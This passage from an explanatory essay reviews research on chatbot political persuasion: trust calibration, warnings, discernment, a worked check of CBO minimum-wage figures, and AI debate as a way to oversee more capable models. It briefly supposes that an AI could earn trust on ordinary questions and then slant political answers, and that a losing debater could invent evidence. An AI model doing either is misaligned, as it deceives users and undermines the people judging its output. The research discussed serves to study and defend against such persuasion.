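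| Second experiment: signing (percentage points) | 16 | 20 |

Supplying facts was clearly better at changing opinions, but for signatures it was about level with the other prompts in the first experiment and the weakest of eight strategies in the second. It still raised the share of people who signed by about 16 percentage points, so a campaign that relied on statistics would lose some signatures but far from all of them. The best strategy, which let the model combine all the techniques, added 23.7 points, and helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2.

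A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Someone who already wants to end child poverty doesn't need statistics to persuade them, but may not yet have signed a petition. Consistent with this, participants' sense of having learned something correlated strongly with changes in opinion (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

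A persuasive effect on a 0–100 scale therefore can't be converted into votes or signatures. These results also come from paid participants who could sign as soon as the conversation ended. Neither experiment measured anything like getting a supporter to vote three weeks later.

### Learning whom to trust

People who use a chatbot for months can learn how reliable it is. Jones and colleagues tested whether they do in experiments that preceded their comparison of AI and human advisers. Students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth to test how much the students now relied on the AI.

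In the third experiment, the fifth question was always one the student had answered correctly and very confidently, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, while others had received no feedback. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
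| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to distinguish a reliable AI from an unreliable one. Without feedback, they followed the unreliable AI slightly more often, but the two groups had only 97 students in total and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). In an earlier experiment without feedback, students answered questions they were unsure about, and the AI persuaded about 90% of them regardless of its record.

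Feedback made people more resistant to an AI that had been wrong, but easier to mislead when an AI that had been right then argued for a wrong answer. An AI could gain trust in this way by being reliable on ordinary questions, and keep that trust when it gives a slanted answer to a political one. The experiments did not test this, because all five questions were of the same general kind.

Even without feedback, students seemed to notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated how often the AI was wrong at 4.0 on a seven-point scale when it was always wrong, and at 3.0 when it was always right. But they followed its advice equally often in both cases. Perhaps they trusted their own judgement enough to doubt a single answer, but not enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

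In politics, people seldom get the kind of feedback that helped. A voter might accept a chatbot's argument that a rent cap will shrink the supply of rental homes. If the city rejects the cap, nobody will see what it would have done. If the city adopts it and the supply falls by 3% over five years, higher interest rates may be the cause, and the voter will probably have forgotten the conversation by then. Some political questions also have no correct answer for feedback to reveal.

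A voter can check a chatbot's individual claims, such as whether building permits fell by 31%. Regular checks could show how often the chatbot gets its figures wrong, but not whether it chooses them fairly. If a chatbot had a perfect record on single facts, voters might trust its conclusions more than they should.

Jones and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to politics, where people's views are often part of their identity. The students also had no financial incentive to answer correctly, and five short conversations in one session may not represent months of use well.

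Relying on an AI to check claims might also make people worse at checking them on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone after these discussions, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. This is weak evidence of a loss of skill, because there were few participants, the later sessions used different items that may have been harder, and accuracy on the items people judged before talking to the AI did not change significantly.

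### What a warning does

If people can't learn from experience which political answers to trust, a warning might help, but just telling them that a message comes from an AI seems to do little. *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a policy message as AI-generated did not change its effect, although most participants believed the label. Some people may even take AI as a sign of neutrality. In research reported by Stanford (2025), participants were more open to opposing views when they thought the arguments came from an AI, which they saw as more objective.

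A warning about motives works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before a political conversation with a chatbot. The text explained that language models make unintentional mistakes, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. The chatbot then argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had started near the middle.

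| | People | Topic | Change in persuasion with the general warning (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1,992 | Housing policy | −1.81 (−2.89 to −0.74) |
| Second experiment | 1,216 | One of 15 political questions | −3.23 (−6.51 to 0.04) |

Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), or 2.06 points on a 0–100 scale. Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly.

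The percentage may misstate how much the warning reduced persuasion, because neither experiment had a group that discussed a neutral topic, and part of the measured change may have nothing to do with the AI. For example, if people move 4 points without a warning and 2 points with one, and 1 point in each group comes from careless rating, the warning halves the total change but cuts the real persuasion by two thirds, from 3 points to 1. The randomized comparison between people with and without a warning is still fair.

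In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI had been instructed to argue. This more specific warning reduced persuasion by 3.50 points, about as much as the general warning did. The extra detail apparently gave people little added protection, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

Noticing persuasion during the conversation may not be enough to prevent it. In the UBI experiment, people rated the overt chatbot as far more biased than the one that talked about autumn, but it still changed their views substantially. The experiment did not compare people who noticed the bias with similar people who did not, so the overt chatbot might have been even more persuasive if it had seemed neutral. A warning beforehand may work by making people read the arguments sceptically from the start.

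### More discerning or only more resistant

A useful warning would make people reject bad arguments and still accept good ones. Researchers call the ability to do both *discernment*. The invented figures below show how two warnings could look equally successful against a misleading chatbot.

| | Effect of a sound argument (points) | Effect of a misleading argument (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8 | 8 |
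| Warning that lowers trust in everything | 4 | 4 |
| Warning that improves discernment | 8 | 4 |

Orchinik and Rand did not compare accurate with inaccurate arguments, so their results fit either warning. They say future work should look for ways to keep the benefits of accurate AI. General trust in AI did not clearly fall, which is mildly encouraging, but someone can keep trusting AI with recipes while rejecting everything it says about housing.

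Direct evidence shows that suspicion can block accurate arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT discuss economic policy with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the usual view among academic economists. Its instructions were to persuade them of that view without making up evidence. One of the six beliefs it tried to change was that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.

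| What people read beforehand | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT may be biased towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest message reduced the effect by 28% (16% to 40%) and lowered the share of people who completely abandoned their original belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who read this message wrote more and argued back more than people who had read nothing, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. General trust in chatbots also fell slightly.

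A fourth group read a notice that named no party and said AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The notice had no detectable effect, unlike the general warning in Orchinik and Rand's study. The wording may explain the difference, because their warning mentioned manipulation, while this notice described AI as a helpful tool that developers try to keep balanced. The subject could also matter, since beliefs about how the economy works may respond differently to warnings than opinions about what the government should do.

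The party messages show that distrust reduces the effect of arguments that are at least meant to be truthful, but they don't show whether it would have reduced the effect of false ones more. The economists' view is also open to dispute on some topics.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured discernment directly, but with single claims rather than conversations. Some of their 749 American participants learned about common persuasion tactics, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and practised spotting them. They also read a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false. All participants then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones.

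The briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on average, which could be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points (0.03 to 0.80) on unfamiliar claims and 0.04 (−0.43 to 0.50) on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical with and without the briefing. So training can make people a little more discerning without making them cynical, but the briefing took far more effort than reading a four-sentence warning.

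The reminder may be important. When the researchers gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of tactics without the reminder, the model's rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims did not fall. The list did not lower people's belief in true claims, with or without the reminder.

Sorting true claims from false ones is also not enough to resist a selective argument. Suppose there are 20 sound studies of rent caps, ten favourable and ten unfavourable. A chatbot instructed to oppose caps can always cite five unfavourable ones. If a neutral source picked five at random, the chance that all five would be unfavourable is only 1.6%, so getting five unfavourable studies from that source would be a good reason to think that most of the evidence is unfavourable. Getting the same five from the chatbot tells the reader almost nothing about the balance of evidence.

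A reader who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade should give its true facts less weight than the same facts from a neutral source. But giving less weight to accurate claims is a mistake when the chatbot is summarising fairly, and a reader can't tell from a general warning which kind of answer they have been given.

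## A worked check: two opposite arguments from the same official figures

A reader has to check an argument to find out whether it is a fair summary. Raising the U.S. federal minimum wage is a good example, because a single official report contains enough true figures to argue for it and against it. The minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. According to Kolhatkar (2026), in *Step One for the New Congress*, many people want raising it to be the new Congress's first order of business after the November 2026 midterms. Chen and colleagues also used the minimum wage in their benchmark, but their chatbots argued only against it.

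### Two arguments in which every figure is true

The Congressional Budget Office (2021), or CBO, is a nonpartisan agency that analyses bills for Congress. In *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021*, it estimated what would happen if the minimum rose in steps to $15 by June 2025. A supporter could write:

> Congress should raise the minimum wage to $15. According to the nonpartisan CBO, 17 million workers would otherwise earn less than that, and many of the 10 million who earn slightly more would also be affected. People working at the higher wages would receive an extra $509 billion by 2031. The number of people in poverty would fall by 0.9 million. All this would add just $54 billion to the federal deficit.

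An opponent could write:

> Congress should not raise the minimum wage to $15. According to the nonpartisan CBO, it would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers, and the loss could reach 2.7 million. Young people with little education would suffer more than their share of the job losses. Half of those left jobless would leave the labour force. Lost work would cost people $175 billion in pay by 2031, and the federal deficit would grow by $54 billion.

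Real campaigners did much the same. As Restaurant Business reported at the time, both sides thought the CBO's figures proved them right.

### Listing the claims and tracing them

The first step is to list the factual claims. The second is to mark the ones the conclusion depends on, by crossing out each claim in turn and asking whether the argument would still be convincing. The third is to look up each claim in the original source.

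| Claim | Side | Does the conclusion depend on it? | The CBO's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million workers below $15 | For | Yes | 17 million in an average week in 2025 |
| 10 million slightly above $15 | For | No | Pay would rise for many of them, but not all |
| $509 billion in extra pay | For | Yes | Total for 2021–2031, before subtracting lost pay |
| 0.9 million fewer people in poverty | For | Yes | 0.9 million in 2025, with no range |
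| 1.4 million fewer people in work | Against | Yes | Average estimate for 2025, or 0.9% of employment |
| The loss could reach 2.7 million | Against | No | A one-third chance of a loss between 1.0 and 2.7 million |
| Young, less educated people lose most | Against | No | A disproportionate share, with no number |
| Half leave the labour force | Against | No | Half of the 1.4 million, by 2025 |
| $175 billion in lost pay | Against | Yes | Total for 2021–2031 |
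| $54 billion on the deficit | Both | No | Total for 2021–2031 |

All ten claims pass, so a fact-checking pipeline should give both arguments an error rate of 0%.

Reading the original is important because second-hand reports can change what its figures mean. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that the increase would raise wages for "at least 17 million people", and the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, wrote that it would benefit 27 million. But the 17 million are all the workers who would otherwise earn less than the new minimum, and they would either get a raise or become jobless, according to the Congressional Budget Office's online tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*. If all the lost jobs were theirs, about 15.6 million would get a raise. The confusion is understandable because an earlier Congressional Budget Office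 report (2019) counted 17 million people who would get raises and 1.3 million others who would become jobless.

### Denominators, baselines and dates

The fourth step is to look for signs that the writer chose the figures selectively, starting with what each number is a share of. A loss of 1.4 million jobs is 0.9% of all employment but about 8% of the 17 million workers below $15. The 8% is approximate because the CBO expected some losses among better-paid workers too. A supporter would quote the smaller percentage and an opponent the larger. It also helps to divide large totals by the number of people or years they cover. The $509 billion, shared among up to 27 million workers over ten years, is very roughly $1,900 a year each, and the $54 billion is about $5 billion a year.

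The CBO compared employment in 2025 under the bill with a baseline of employment in 2025 without it. If employment would have grown by 5 million without the bill (an invented figure), it would still have grown by 3.6 million with it. The estimate is also a count for an average week, so it could mean that a small group is out of work all year or that a much larger group has short spells without a job.

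Then there are the dates. Congress never passed the 2021 bill, and the year it was meant to take full effect is over. In the Congressional Budget Office's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), the agency analysed a newer bill with a higher minimum and found smaller effects:

| | $15 by 2025 (2021 report) | $17 by 2029 (2023 report) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers below the new minimum | 17 million | 8.9 million |
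| Fewer people in work, average estimate | 1.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Fewer people in work, median estimate | 1.0 million | 0.5 million |
| Fewer people in poverty | 0.9 million | 0.4 million |

The CBO warns that the two reports are not directly comparable, because the bills and the economic forecasts differ. It had also lowered its estimate of how strongly employment responds to the minimum wage because of newer research, so anyone who still quotes the 2021 figures is probably exaggerating, whichever side they are on. Neither report covers the latest proposal, a $25 minimum by 2032 (News 12, *$25 an hour?*, 2026).

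### Ranges and causal wording

The CBO gave a median estimate of 1.0 million fewer people in work, meaning that the true number was equally likely to be higher or lower. It also put the chance of a loss between about zero and 1.0 million at one third, and the chance of a loss between 1.0 and 2.7 million at one third. Subtracting each third from a half gives the rest:

| Employment in 2025 | Chance |
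|---|---|
| No fall, or a rise | About 1 in 6 |
| Falls by up to 1.0 million | 1 in 3 |
| Falls by 1.0 to 2.7 million | 1 in 3 |
| Falls by more than 2.7 million | About 1 in 6 |

The loss could exceed 2.7 million, but no loss was about as likely. The opponent mentions only the possible large loss.

The average is higher than the median because very large losses were possible and very large gains were not. For example, five equally likely losses of 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 4.0 million have a median of 1.0 million and an average of 1.4 million. Both numbers are legitimate, but an average shouldn't be compared with a median. American Experiment's *CBO: A $15 minimum wage will lead to 1.4 million job losses* describes the 2021 results as similar to the earlier ones "but with higher job losses". However, the 2019 estimate of 1.3 million used median values, and the CBO explained that the same method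 would have given a lower figure, 1.1 million, in 2021.

The CBO's estimate of 0.9 million fewer people in poverty depends partly on employment, because more people would escape poverty if fewer lost their jobs. The CBO gave no range for this estimate, which can make it look more certain than the employment figure. It is also a net figure, since some families would fall into poverty while others rose out of it.

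The wording of American Experiment's headline is also a problem, because "will lead to" presents the average of many simulated outcomes as a prediction. Nobody observed these job losses, and the CBO says the research behind its estimates varies widely. Many studies have found that raising the minimum wage has little or no effect on employment, while many others have found substantial losses.

### What each side left out

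The supporter leaves out the people who would lose work, and the opponent leaves out those who would earn more. The selection is clearest in the pay figures. The CBO put the $509 billion gain and the $175 billion loss in one sentence, right after the net result, a gain of $333 billion for affected workers. Each writer quotes half of that sentence and leaves out the net result. The opponent's version is more misleading here because it suggests that low-paid workers would lose money as a group.

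Neither writer explains who would pay. The CBO expected higher prices and lower business income, with the losses concentrated among the richest fifth of families. According to its online tool, a higher minimum generally lowers average family income overall, although it raises the income of most low-wage workers. A reader who saw both arguments would still not know this, or that there was a fair chance of no job losses. A fair summary might be:

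In 2021 the CBO estimated that a $15 minimum wage by 2025 would raise pay for most of the 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less. Its average estimate was that 1.4 million fewer people would have jobs, with a two-thirds chance of a loss between about zero and 2.7 million. It also expected 0.9 million fewer people to be in poverty. Affected workers would gain $333 billion overall by 2031, while businesses and customers would bear higher costs. The CBO has since lowered its estimate of how strongly employment responds to minimum wage increases, and a new proposal would need its own estimate.

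This check doesn't settle whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. Two people could accept all of it and still disagree about how many lost jobs are acceptable in return for less poverty.

### How many claims to check

Checking ten claims from one report is manageable. The AI in the debating experiments made about 37 claims per conversation. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take more than six hours, so most readers can check only a sample.

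Suppose 11 of the 37 claims are false. The chance that a randomly chosen claim is true is 26 in 37. If it is, 25 of the remaining 36 are true, and so on. The chance that five random checks find nothing wrong is:

26/37 × 25/36 × 24/35 × 23/34 × 22/33 ≈ 0.15

Five checks therefore have an 85% chance of finding at least one false claim. The chance is much lower when fewer claims are false:

| False claims out of 37 | Chance of finding one in 5 checks | In 10 checks |
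|---|---|---|
| 11 | 85% | 98% |
| 4 | 46% | 73% |
| 1 | 14% | 27% |

If four claims are false, a reader needs 19 checks, or more than three hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Five clean checks are good evidence that the argument isn't full of errors, but weak evidence that it has none.

The calculation works even if the errors come in clusters, as long as the reader chooses which claims to check at random, for instance by numbering them and using a random number generator. Readers who pick suspicious-looking claims will probably find more errors, but can't use the result to estimate the total number. Even a random sample gives only a rough estimate. If two out of ten checked claims are false, the best guess is about seven in the whole argument, but the 95% interval runs from 2 to 18.

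Random checks measure how reliable the chatbot is in general, but they can easily miss the claims that matter most. If the conclusion depends on three of the 37 claims, there is a 64% chance that five random checks will include none of them, so those three need checking separately. Even if all three are correct, that reveals little about the other 34, because a chatbot may get famous figures right and obscure ones wrong. Checking the three central claims and a random five of the rest would take about 80 minutes. However, even checking every claim in the two minimum-wage arguments would not find a false figure.

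### Asking for the opposing case

A quicker way to find missing figures is to ask a chatbot for the strongest case on the other side. Someone who had read only the supporter's argument would almost certainly learn about the 1.4 million jobs this way. The model that wrote the first argument can also write the opposing one, but it may repeat its own factual errors. A model from another company is less likely to make the same errors, though it may have learned from much the same texts.

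The opposing case is also one-sided, and it may persuade for the same reasons as the original. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people changed their opinions more after talking with a chatbot that opposed their view than after talking with either of two other chatbots. Their new opinions weren't necessarily better supported, though the change may be a sign of open-mindedness. Order can also matter, since earlier research found that judges of AI debates may favour whoever speaks second. It is safer to ask for both cases at once, at the same length, and look for anything both leave out.

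### Two AIs debating before a judge

Researchers have tested a more formal version of this idea, mainly as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare this setup with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

An influential early study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used questions about science fiction stories that the AIs could read but the judges could not.

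| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. If that adviser argued for the wrong side, there was no opponent to expose its errors.

The debaters also had a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. In a debate about the minimum wage, such a tool would mark every figure in both arguments as genuine.

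In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested a subject closer to politics, disputed claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). But when judges had started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it.

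Rahman and colleagues report an improvement of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are differences between debate and the single adviser. Compared with their own first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The difference is larger for the mainstream group because the single adviser made that group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could be due to chance.

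In an experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, with a single adviser. The whole study had 507 participants, but the percentages imply only about 92 in this debate group. The margin of error on 57.6% is therefore about 10 points, so the judges may have done no better than chance. They had also started below 50%, and people who do badly partly through bad luck tend to improve on a second try. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, as 75% of judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right.

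Debate did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary. The study tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and nobody knows whether this pattern holds for politics.

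One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This suggests asking a second model what, if anything, is wrong or missing in an argument, and then checking its answer. Including "if anything" lets the model answer without inventing objections. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's answer only if it passes specific checks, however well the model argues. If each check lets through 20% of false claims, two independent checks together let through 4%. But people can carry out a check wrongly, and it is hard to design one for whether figures were selected fairly.

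All these experiments used questions with a right answer. The question of whether Congress should raise the minimum wage doesn't have one, so a debate can expose a missing figure but can't show which side deserves to win. Unsure judges may also have little protection against the wrong side's arguments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, even answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time.

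### Consulting a systematic review

In a systematic review, researchers decide in advance which studies qualify, search for all of them and assess their quality. This addresses selective evidence, because a proper review has to include the studies on both sides. For a factual question such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, a good recent review is therefore better evidence than a debate between two chatbots. It is also quicker to read than the individual studies, though reading the review itself is safer than relying on a chatbot's summary.

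Researchers can disagree about which studies a review should include, and a review misses anything published after it. The CBO reviewed the research on employment for its 2019 report and lowered its estimate in 2023. A review may also not cover the policy in question. The CBO's 2023 estimate of how teenage employment responds in the short term applies to minimum-wage increases of about the average past size, but going from $7.25 to $25 would more than triple the wage.
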